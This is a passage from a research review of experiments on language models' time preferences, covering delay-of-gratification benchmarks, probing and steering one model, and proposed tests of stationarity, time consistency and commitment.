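Much of the conflict probably comes from how the researchers asked their questions. *EconEvals* presented one choice at a time and asked the model to explain its reasoning. Mazyaki and colleagues asked for a single number, so GPT-4o had to work through eight comparisons without writing anything down. Mazeika and colleagues also wanted one-word answers, but each answer concerned just two options. They then fitted a curve to many of these answers, and such a curve can be smooth even when individual answers are erratic.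 If a model chooses to wait 30% of the time for $1,100, 50% for $1,200 and 70% for $1,300, its indifference point is $1,200, even though its answers are often inconsistent.

The studies also asked different questions. *EconEvals* asked what GPT-4o would choose for a user, while Mazeika and colleagues asked for the model's own preference. The amounts ranged from 13 cents to $30,000. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times under the same name, so the researchers may not all have tested the same model. An experiment that varied one of these features at a time could identify why the results differ. For now, the hyperbolic curve, the 6.7% rate and the scattered answers are best read as descriptions of how GPT-4o answered particular questions, not as three estimates of one underlying time preference.

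### Consistency in choices without delays

A model might lack a stable discount function because it lacks stable preferences in general. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models for stable preferences, using 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot. They presented the events in pairs, asked which event the model preferred, and swapped the order to cancel out any bias towards the first option.

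The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sets of three options, compared with the 25% expected if they chose at random between each pair. A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. But a ranking that predicts answers to paired questions doesn't fully predict behaviour elsewhere. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the best models named their highest-ranked option only a little more than 60% of the time.

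They also tested a condition close to the one Wentworth places on value functions. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final outcomes. In one scenario, the good outcome has a 70% probability from the first start and 20% from the second. If a model gives the good outcome a utility of 1 and the bad one 0, it should give the two starts utilities of 0.7 and 0.2.

The researchers estimated the rewards for the two final outcomes that best explained all four of a model's utilities. The remaining error fell substantially as models got larger. When the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, the error stayed high, so the good fit was not guaranteed for any four numbers. Larger models seem to value some situations for what they lead to. But the scenarios did not vary how long the outcomes took to arrive, so a model with any discount function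 could pass.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models from several families complied more often when they could write out their reasoning before answering, a setting usually called thinking mode. In thinking mode, the small model Qwen3-4B also chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly by expected value, switching to the gamble as soon as the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum.

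Emotional prompts changed this pattern more than the axiom scores. When the model was told to feel even mild fear, it refused every gamble, however favourable. This was a drastic change in its preferences, but refusing every gamble is consistent, so the axioms allow it. They likewise allow any attitude to delay. High scores on these tests therefore make it more plausible that a model has stable preferences over dated rewards, but they do not show what those preferences are or whether they hold when the date changes.

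### Choosing under a deadline

Some choices about time have a right answer whatever the discount function. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years, and set a deadline for the money to be useful. If the deadline is between one and five years away, the larger sum comes too late, so even a perfectly patient agent should take the $20,000.

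Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B without a thinking mode, chose the useless option 47% to 53% of the time. The researchers found that its choice depended on where the options appeared in the prompt, while the size of the later sum and the labels on the options had almost no effect. A rate near 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was unsure, since a model that always picked the option in the same position would be perfectly predictable and still choose wrongly half the time.

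Without a deadline, the same model kept its preference when the researchers swapped the order of the options. A model that answers the usual question about sooner and later money consistently may therefore still fail to use time correctly in a slightly harder one. Averaging over both orders, as many studies do, would hide the problem, because a model that chooses by position would look the same as one that is indifferent.

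Of 29 other models given the same test, only leading commercial models chose the deliverable option 95% to 100% of the time: the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. The smaller Claude models relied on a simple either-or rule that failed when the deadline was further away, so testing only the one-to-five-year range would have overstated their ability to reason about deadlines. The test measures planning more than time preference, but any test of time preference requires at least this much planning ability.

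### Locating and shifting the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also examined how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between the sooner and the later option. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from the model's internal activity which option it leaned towards. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time. They also copied activity from one run into another to find which components changed the answer. These methods and two others pointed to the middle and upper layers, 17 to 35, and especially to an attention component at layer 24.

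At those layers, the model represents time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, this representation is reduced to a binary signal for the sooner or later option. The model therefore has detailed information about time horizons that it doesn't always use when choosing, which fits with its failure on the deadline test.

To shift the model's preference, the researchers added a fixed pattern of activity to a chosen layer as it ran. At layer 22, a strong push towards the long term multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. When the model wrote freely, this push also moved its advice from dealing with emergencies towards strategy. A push towards the short term lowered the odds of a long-term answer. Pushing harder still made the text deteriorate.

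Steering is better evidence than the probe alone, because a probe can detect information that has no influence on behaviour. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the probe was most accurate. These layers aren't dedicated to time, since a second probe on much the same layers detected how reliable a chain of reasoning was with over 95% accuracy. Steering a model towards later rewards also doesn't show that it uses the same mechanism for every choice about time. The researchers tested steering on one small model and call the evidence suggestive.

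### Waiting one turn at a time

Questionnaires record choices made at a single moment. Two studies from the same group instead tested whether models would keep waiting over a simulated 20 minutes. They adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat immediately or get two by waiting. At each simulated minute, the model could eat its marshmallow and end the episode, or keep waiting. If it waited until the end, it received two.

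In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 episodes with eight models, most of them small or old by 2026, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. They varied the age the model was told to play, how much it liked sweets, whether it could see other agents' choices, and whether it had to ask itself questions before deciding. Averaged over all conditions, 17.6% of agents took the single marshmallow rather than waiting for more, and 6.2% did so in the first minute.

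Impatience can explain why some agents ate at once, but it can't easily explain why others waited and then gave up. Suppose an agent waits at minute 5 because it values two marshmallows in 15 minutes more than one now. At minute 6, the single marshmallow is still available immediately, but the two are only 14 minutes away. Under any discount function that falls with delay, whether exponential or hyperbolic, the agent now has more reason to wait. The hyperbolic agent that abandoned its plan for 100 points on day 12 differs because its smaller reward was also far away when it made the plan.

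The late failures need another explanation. In one published episode, GPT-4o-mini, playing an adult with neutral feelings about sweets, waited until minute 17 and then ate the marshmallow. Random slips may account for many such cases, since the researchers allowed some randomness in the models' answers and each episode gave them 20 chances to slip. A slip chance of only about 0.7% per minute would be enough to produce the overall failure rate after the first minute. But two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, failed more often again near the end, which a constant rate of slips would not produce. Misunderstanding the rules accounted for under 2% of the reasons agents gave, though it appeared mostly in late failures.

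*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) used the same task with only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Over 19,200 episodes, 24.1% of agents ate early, about half of them in the first minute. The table shows how each change to the prompt multiplied the odds of eating at any given minute. For example, an odds ratio of 8.65 for a child means that if an adult has a 1% chance of eating in a given minute, a child has about an 8% chance.

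| Change to the prompt | Eight models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior instead of adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Neutral about sweets instead of craving them | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Required to question itself instead of allowed to | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Alone instead of able to see others | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The assigned roles had by far the largest effects. When the researchers removed both the age and the attitude to sweets, almost every agent waited to the end. A model told to play a child who craves sweets is following instructions when it eats the marshmallow, as is a model told to be afraid when it refuses to gamble. The failure rates of 17.6% and 24.1% therefore depend mostly on how many such roles the researchers included, and are weak evidence of how patient the models are without a role.

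The two studies disagree about whether seeing other agents affects waiting. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ate early slightly less often when it couldn't see other agents (76.3% of isolated agents waited to the end, compared with 75.4% of the others), but the eight models together showed no difference. The samples seem to overlap, since both papers report exactly 15 invalid episodes, and the larger study classifies the reasons for 4,545 early choices by Gemini, close to the 4,619 recorded in the smaller one. If the larger study includes the smaller one's data, the other seven models together must have eaten early slightly more often when isolated. The disagreement would then come from differences between models, since the task and prompts were the same, and the larger study would add little independent support to the smaller one.

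Bogdanov and colleagues also sorted the reasons agents gave for eating. In the first few minutes, 43% cited an impulse or craving, but near the end only 16% did, and 20% cited tiredness. Nothing in the task tires a model, and the researchers think the models were probably repeating how people write about self-control, though they add that a long wait also offers more to complain about. These explanations are weak evidence about why a model gave up.

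### Whether reasoning makes choices more consistent

Tak and colleagues found that thinking improved consistency, and Mazyaki and colleagues found that only two reasoning models followed instructions about time. But in the marshmallow task, agents that had to question themselves gave up slightly more often. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that writing out its reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters more biased towards immediate rewards, but made one with 8 billion more patient.

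Part of the disagreement comes from treating consistency and patience as the same thing. Reasoning can lead an agent to a consistent preference for taking money early, so a shift towards sooner rewards is not in itself a loss of coherence. "Reasoning" also refers to different procedures. Thinking mode lets a model work on the problem as it was trained to, while the marshmallow agents had to use a tool that presented them with questions, even when they had nothing to work out. Manakina and colleagues suggest that this drew the agents' attention to the temptation.

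Bogdanov and colleagues make a stronger claim against long reasoning. Among the agents that ate early, those whose explanations contained more words like "because", "if" and "but" contradicted themselves more often, at a rate of 0.43% in the quarter with the fewest such words and 1.89% in the quarter with the most. But the correlation was only 0.04, and the measure counts any explanation that favours both waiting and eating as a contradiction. It would count "I should wait, but I'll eat it now", although an agent that writes this is weighing two considerations, and the "but" also adds to the count of reasoning words. The analysis also leaves out the agents that waited, so it can't show whether agents that reasoned more were more likely to eat early.

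Results from two versions of Qwen3-4B are consistent with the view that thinking helps. One version, with thinking on, chose between gambles by expected value. The other, which has no thinking mode, chose according to the position of the options when it faced a deadline. However, both the tasks and the versions differed. Running both versions on the deadline test would show how much of the difference comes from thinking.

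### What the results say about reward training

These experiments compare finished models, which differ in size, data and release date as well as in reward training. Newer models are more reliable in *EconEvals*, perhaps because they had more reinforcement learning, but other differences between the models could also explain it.

The comparison by Mazyaki and colleagues comes closer. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, whose developers used reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, responded strongly to instructions about time, while DeepSeek-Chat and Grok-3 from the same companies did not. Training may have changed the reasoning models' preferences. A simpler explanation is that these models could work through the eight choices before giving a number. The results of Tak and colleagues have the same problem, because turning on thinking mode changes how much a model writes before answering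 but not its training.

The models also had nothing at stake. The money in the questionnaires was imaginary or belonged to an imaginary user. In the marshmallow task, the software recorded 1 point for eating early and 2 for waiting, but the models learned nothing from the points, which did not affect any later task. A model could imitate a careful investor or a hungry child without penalty, even if it would behave differently when its own work depended on the choice. Training with a discount factor changed how many tokens and turns models spent on real tasks, where stopping early could lose them the reward. The questionnaires give no way to predict those choices from an implied interest rate of 5%.

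## How to test whether learned time preferences are coherent

Most experiments on language models' time preferences vary the delay before a reward but not the date on which the model chooses, so they can't show whether the model would keep to a plan. A better test needs a second date of choice, rewards that the agent has some reason to pursue, and an estimate of how often the agent contradicts itself by accident. The same design works for gridworld agents and language models, though the practical problems differ.

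### Fixing the reward, the recipient and the clock

For a gridworld agent, the natural test reward is the one it was trained on, such as the value of the coins it collects. Imaginary dollars have no such link to a language model's training. Credits that the model earns for finished work and can spend on tools later in the same task are closer to a real stake. Before asking about delay, the tester can offer a choice between 5 and 10 credits, both paid on the same turn. If the model doesn't reliably take the 10, it isn't pursuing credits, and its choices between earlier and later credits will reveal little about its time preference.

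The prompt should also name one recipient of the rewards and keep the same one throughout, since a model's advice to a user may reflect bank interest, which doesn't apply to credits the model itself receives.

For a gridworld agent, delay is measured in steps. For a language model, it might be measured in tokens written, conversation turns, dates in the prompt or real time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) separates some of these measures in tests of whether models link a response's length to the time it took to generate. Some versions of the tests give token counts, and others give timestamps, including false ones that make the longer response look faster. Someone testing time preferences could similarly describe the same ten-day delay in a short prompt and in a long one. If the model's answer changes with the length of the prompt, it depends on more than the stated delay.

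### Moving the date of choice

The near, planning and day-10 questions offer 100 points or, a day later, 107. Together they test stationarity, time invariance and time consistency separately:

| Near question | Planning question | Day-10 question | Properties violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 100 | Take 100 | Take 100 | None |
| Take 100 | Wait | Wait | Stationarity and time invariance |
| Take 100 | Wait | Take 100 | Stationarity and time consistency |
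| Take 100 | Take 100 | Wait | Time invariance and time consistency |

Swapping "take 100" and "wait" throughout gives the other four patterns. No pattern violates exactly one property, because any two of the properties imply the third.

A tester who uses a single pair of amounts can miss a reversal, since the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 reverses only when the later amount is between 105 and 110 points. The tester should therefore offer a list of later amounts, as Halevy did, and compare the amounts at which the agent switches to waiting.

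In a gridworld, the agent can answer the planning question by choosing between two one-way doors ten steps before the smaller reward. For the later question, it walks the same ten steps and then chooses at an open fork. For the near question, it starts at the fork.

If the agent sees only its current surroundings and has no memory, the fork looks the same in both cases, so it must choose by the same rule and satisfies time invariance automatically. Testing that property requires an agent that has a memory or can see the clock.

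Memory also determines whether an agent can keep to a plan. Skalse and Abate illustrate this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* with an agent that discounts a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t) and can take 2 points now or 3 on the next step. If it starts at this choice, it prefers the 2 points, because the 3 points are worth only 1.5 to it. If it starts two steps earlier, the same rewards are worth 0.67 and 0.75, so it plans to take the 3 points. A resolute agent has to know how long ago it started to carry out that plan.

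With a language model, the tester can change the date in the prompt, let a conversation run until the simulated day arrives, or wait ten real days. Changing the date is easiest, but a model that correctly reports the new date may not behave in every respect as if that date had come. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year and also inferred it from their use of verb tense. The year the models stated was easy to change, but training on examples with a different year moved the tense-based estimate to the target in only one of eight models. The experiment involved years rather than days and did not test choices about rewards.

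*Dating the Model* (2026) reports that the date in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message, changed scores even on questions whose answers don't depend on the date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found weaker effects on scores. Only 2 of 192 comparisons with random dates were statistically significant, and one of those was an improvement. But January dates shifted the output of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, five times as much as the median date did.

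A useful control is to repeat a choice that involves no delay, such as one between a sure 50 points now and a gamble that pays immediately, under every date in the test. If the agent's answers to that choice change too, the date is affecting something other than time preference.

Waiting ten real days makes no difference to a model with fixed weights and no memory unless the prompt changes. But the developer of a commercial model may update it in that time. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) warns that when a model's output distribution shifts over a long sampling period, more samples do not necessarily make the results more reliable. Asking the same control questions on both dates would help reveal such a shift.

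The tester must also decide whether to show the agent its earlier answer. Halevy hid it, partly because students might want to look consistent to the experimenter. A tester can ask a language model the day-10 question with and without its earlier answer. An agent that waits only when it can see that it planned to wait may be following its earlier answer rather than a lasting preference.

### Making the answers count

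An answer to the planning question means little if the agent can revise it without consequence. Halevy considered three ways to make both answers count, but each has a drawback. If the experimenter pays for both, a student can choose the later payment in one and the earlier payment in the other to spread out the money. If a coin toss decides which answer counts, a student who dislikes risk may give matching answers as a hedge. If the experimenter doesn't announce the second question in advance and then pays only for that answer, students may stop trusting what the experimenter tells them.

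Halevy used the coin toss in his main experiment and the unannounced question in another with 59 students. The share of time-consistent students was similar, at 48% and 42%, so hedging probably did not produce most of the consistency. With software, the tester can avoid the problem by running two copies of the agent from the same saved state, one bound by its planning answer and the other free to choose again.

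Skalse and Abate describe a small environment, Gym, in which naive, sophisticated and resolute agents all behave differently. The agent can go home or buy a gym membership, which loses it 1 point. With a membership, it can go home or exercise, which loses it 16 points and gains it 30 on the next step. With a discount function of 1/(1 + t), buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent now prefers to go home.

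The tester can add a commitment option, a contract that costs an extra 0.5 points, includes the membership, and obliges the agent to exercise. For a language model, the membership could be a tool that costs 1 credit, and the exercise could be a tedious check that costs 16 credits and earns 30 on the next turn.

| Agent | Without the contract | When offered the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys the membership, then goes home | Declines, because it expects to exercise anyway |
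| Sophisticated | Goes home at once | Signs and exercises |
| Resolute | Buys the membership and exercises | Declines |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Buys the membership and exercises | Declines |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | Goes home at once | Declines |
| Random | Goes home at once half the time, quits after buying a quarter, exercises a quarter | Signs half the time |

The contract distinguishes a sophisticated agent from a consistently impatient one. Without the contract, both go home, but the impatient agent (γ = 0.5) values the whole plan at −1.5 and would refuse the contract even if it were free. To distinguish the resolute agent from the patient exponential one (γ = 0.9), the tester can start both with the membership. The resolute agent then has no earlier plan to keep, so it goes home, while the patient agent exercises.

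An agent that pays for the contract expects its later choice to differ from the one it prefers now. By its preferences at the start, the sophisticated agent gains 0.5 points compared with going home, so paying doesn't by itself mean that it is being exploited. Selling commitment becomes exploitation when the seller also creates the temptation, as a trader does by charging a fee to stay away.

An agent with consistent preferences may also buy the contract if it makes mistakes. Suppose it does not discount but chooses wrongly one time in ten. After buying the membership, it would expect to lose 1.4 points from going home by mistake, so it would gain by buying protection for 0.5. Without the contract, it would usually exercise, while the sophisticated agent would not buy the membership.

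An agent that declines the contract may still be inconsistent, since naive agents decline it too. People also often decline such offers. Halevy cites field studies in which 11% took up savings accounts designed to help them stop smoking, and 35% took up pay schemes with a commitment.

As a further test, the tester can ask the agent to give up points to swap one of the 60- and 100-point claims for the other, and then to give up more points to swap back. An agent that accepts both swaps has lost points it could have kept. The tester should also offer to take a point in return for nothing, to check whether the agent is choosing at random. A random agent accepts both swaps a quarter of the time, but it also accepts the worthless offer half the time.

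### Separating noise from incoherence

An agent with coherent preferences will still look incoherent if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. If each answer flips with probability 0.1, independently of the others, two answers that should match will differ whenever exactly one of them flips. The probability of this is

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Noise will make the agent show at least one violation across the near, planning and day-10 questions 27% of the time. It also hides real reversals, because two answers that should differ will match 18% of the time.

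The tester can estimate the noise by asking exactly the same question twice. If the two answers differ in a share m of cases, the chance q that noise flips an answer satisfies m = 2q(1 − q). Reversals between dates are evidence of incoherence only if they are clearly more common than m. With 100 independent answers to each of two questions and a 10% flip rate, chance would rarely make the two rates of waiting differ by more than about 8 percentage points. If the model always picks its most likely next token, it will repeat its answer, so asking twice can't measure the noise.

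Real agents probably make more mistakes when two options are close in value. Skalse and Abate model this with Boltzmann rationality, in which an agent chooses an option of value V with probability proportional to e^(βV), and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, agents facing the choice between 100 points and 107 a day later would wait this often:

| Agent | Waits on the near question | Waits on the planning question |
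|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 84% | 73% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 6% | 72% |

The exponential agent satisfies stationarity, yet its rate of waiting falls by 11 percentage points. Delay shrinks the difference in value between the two options, so mistakes become more common. A difference in rates therefore doesn't prove a reversal. A safer measure is the later amount at which the agent waits half the time. This amount is about 105.3 points on both questions for the exponential agent, but falls from 110 to 105 for the hyperbolic agent.

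### Checking order, labels and trust

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly does not remove a model's bias towards the option in one position. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the later, larger sum when it came second, but only 23% of the time when it came first. The average of 62% mostly reflects the order of the options rather than a mild preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later sum 96% of the time in one order and 92% in the other. A tester should ask every question in both orders and with different labels, such as a/b and x/y, and report the results separately before averaging them.

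A test should include some amounts that make the right answer obvious. Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised the later payment to as much as 20 times the immediate one to find where each model switched to waiting. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of 27 questions, but on only 10 when it wrote out its reasoning. In one case it chose $31 today over a guaranteed $620 in a week, although the models had appeared very patient on the standard questionnaire.

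The search for the switching point repeatedly halved the range of possible amounts, so one wrong answer could exclude the true switching point. If each answer has a 10% chance of being flipped, five answers in a row are all correct only 59% of the time. Asking about each amount on a fixed list several times would avoid this problem.

An agent may also take the sooner reward because it doubts that the later one will arrive. Halevy ran his main experiment in two waves, a week apart, and students in the second wave saw some from the first get paid. Stationarity and time consistency either both held or both failed for 58% of students in the first wave and 70% in the second. Trust may have affected the answers, but average choices didn't differ significantly between the waves.

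For an artificial agent, the tester can run some episodes in which delayed rewards always arrive and others in which one in ten never arrives. If the agent's choices depend on this history, part of its apparent discounting is a response to the risk that rewards won't arrive. Economists often add a short delay to every payment so that all options are equally certain, but this also removes the immediate reward that present bias depends on.

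### What choices cannot reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Most of its methods assume that the agent discounts exponentially. Skalse and Abate studied what remains unknown when the agent may discount in some other way, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses a choice between a reward now and one several steps later. Here are three agents facing such a choice:

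| Reward now | Reward after three steps | Discounting | Value of taking the reward now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 64 | Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 2 | 0 |

For all three agents, taking the reward now is worth 2 more than waiting, so with β = 1 each takes it 88% of the time. An observer who sees only this choice cannot tell the agents apart. Even if the observer knew that the agent was hyperbolic with k = 1, two possibilities would remain.

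This matters if someone uses the inferred rewards to make more patient decisions for the agent. With γ = 0.9, the reward of 32 is worth 23.3 now, so waiting is better than taking the 10. But if the rewards are really 2 and 0, waiting gains nothing.

Skalse and Abate prove that if two discount functions differ at some delay that can occur, there is an environment in which every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour under one discount function but different behaviour under the other. If the two functions give different weights to a delay of one step, the same is true of nearly every environment whose episodes have a maximum length. Both results hold whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute.

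These results apply to behaviour in one fixed environment, but a tester can change the environment. If the later reward is only one step away, it is worth 16, 32 and 0 to the three agents, so their choices will differ. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that combined several environments to narrow down the possible rewards, though only for agents with exponential discounting. A tester who sets the rewards has a further advantage over an observer if the agent values points in proportion to their number.

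### Testing without assuming a utility function

An agent might value the tenth point of reward less than the first. *Testable Implications of Models of Intertemporal Choice* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2020) presents a test that allows for this. It checks whether a person's choices fit exponential discounting with some discount factor up to 1 and some utility function in which each extra dollar adds no more value than the one before.

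The test uses choices from budgets, in which a person divides a sum between two dates and the experimenter varies the dates and the interest on the later payment. Suppose a person with $500 takes $200 sooner and $300 later at 0% interest. Since waiting earns nothing, an exponential agent would make this choice only if it didn't discount. At 3% interest, the same person takes $300 sooner and leaves $200 to grow to $206. An agent that doesn't discount would never take more on the sooner date when waiting earns interest, so no exponential discount function and utility function of this kind can explain both choices.

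The general condition extends such comparisons across all of a person's budgets, and a computer can check it efficiently. Echenique and colleagues applied it to data from two earlier experiments, one with 97 people who each made 45 choices and another with 1,060 people who each made 12. The table shows the share of people whose choices fitted each model.

| Model | 97 people | 1,060 people |
|---|---|---|
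| Exponential discounting | 30% | 21% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic discounting | 30% | 22% |
| A separate utility function for each date | 52% | 43% |

Allowing extra weight on the present explained almost none of the failures, and about half of the people failed even the most permissive model. But the test is pass-or-fail, so a few careless choices could make someone with stable preferences fail.

People in the experiments also made all their payment choices on one date, so testing time consistency would require offering them the same budgets again later. The test also cannot distinguish exponential discounting from present bias in people who never take money on the earliest date. In the smaller experiment, more than 80% of those who passed took no money on that date. Echenique and colleagues advise making the earliest payment cheap enough that people will take some of it.

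Budgets may reveal less about a gridworld agent, because an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of points usually puts its whole budget on whichever date gives the higher discounted total. Its choice then shows only which date it prefers. Questions about single payments work better for such an agent, and they are what researchers usually ask language models. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) cites a 2018 paper by Pawel Dziewulski that tests exponential discounting with pairwise choices of this kind.

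### Matching the test to the claim

All these methods measure an agent at one point in time. To test whether training produces coherence, the tester must ask the same questions before, during and after training, including some that never appear in the training. A comparison agent should train for just as long on rewards that don't depend on timing. Otherwise, the tester could mistake better reading or arithmetic for more coherent preferences.

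Offering an agent real swaps can show whether it incurs the losses described in money-pump arguments, but no experiment can decide whether the agent ought to be coherent. Schwarz, for example, finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity, so on his view a measured violation of stationarity would not by itself be a fault.

| Design | Normative claim: agents ought to be coherent | Predictive claim: training will make them so | Descriptive claim: this agent is so |
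|---|---|---|---|
| Several delays on one date | Cannot test it | Cannot test it alone | Tests stationarity |
| Near, planning and day-10 questions | Cannot test it | Cannot test it alone | Tests all three time properties |
| Gym with a contract | Cannot test it | Cannot test it alone | Tests whether the agent foresees and prevents a reversal |
| Paid swaps on two dates | Tests whether losses occur, not whether they are irrational | Cannot test it alone | Tests whether the agent pays for trades that it later reverses |
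| Budgets on one date | Cannot test it | Cannot test it alone | Tests whether choices fit exponential discounting on that date |
| Any of these tests before, during and after training, with a comparison agent | Cannot test it | Tests it for that kind of agent and training | Tests the agent at each stage |
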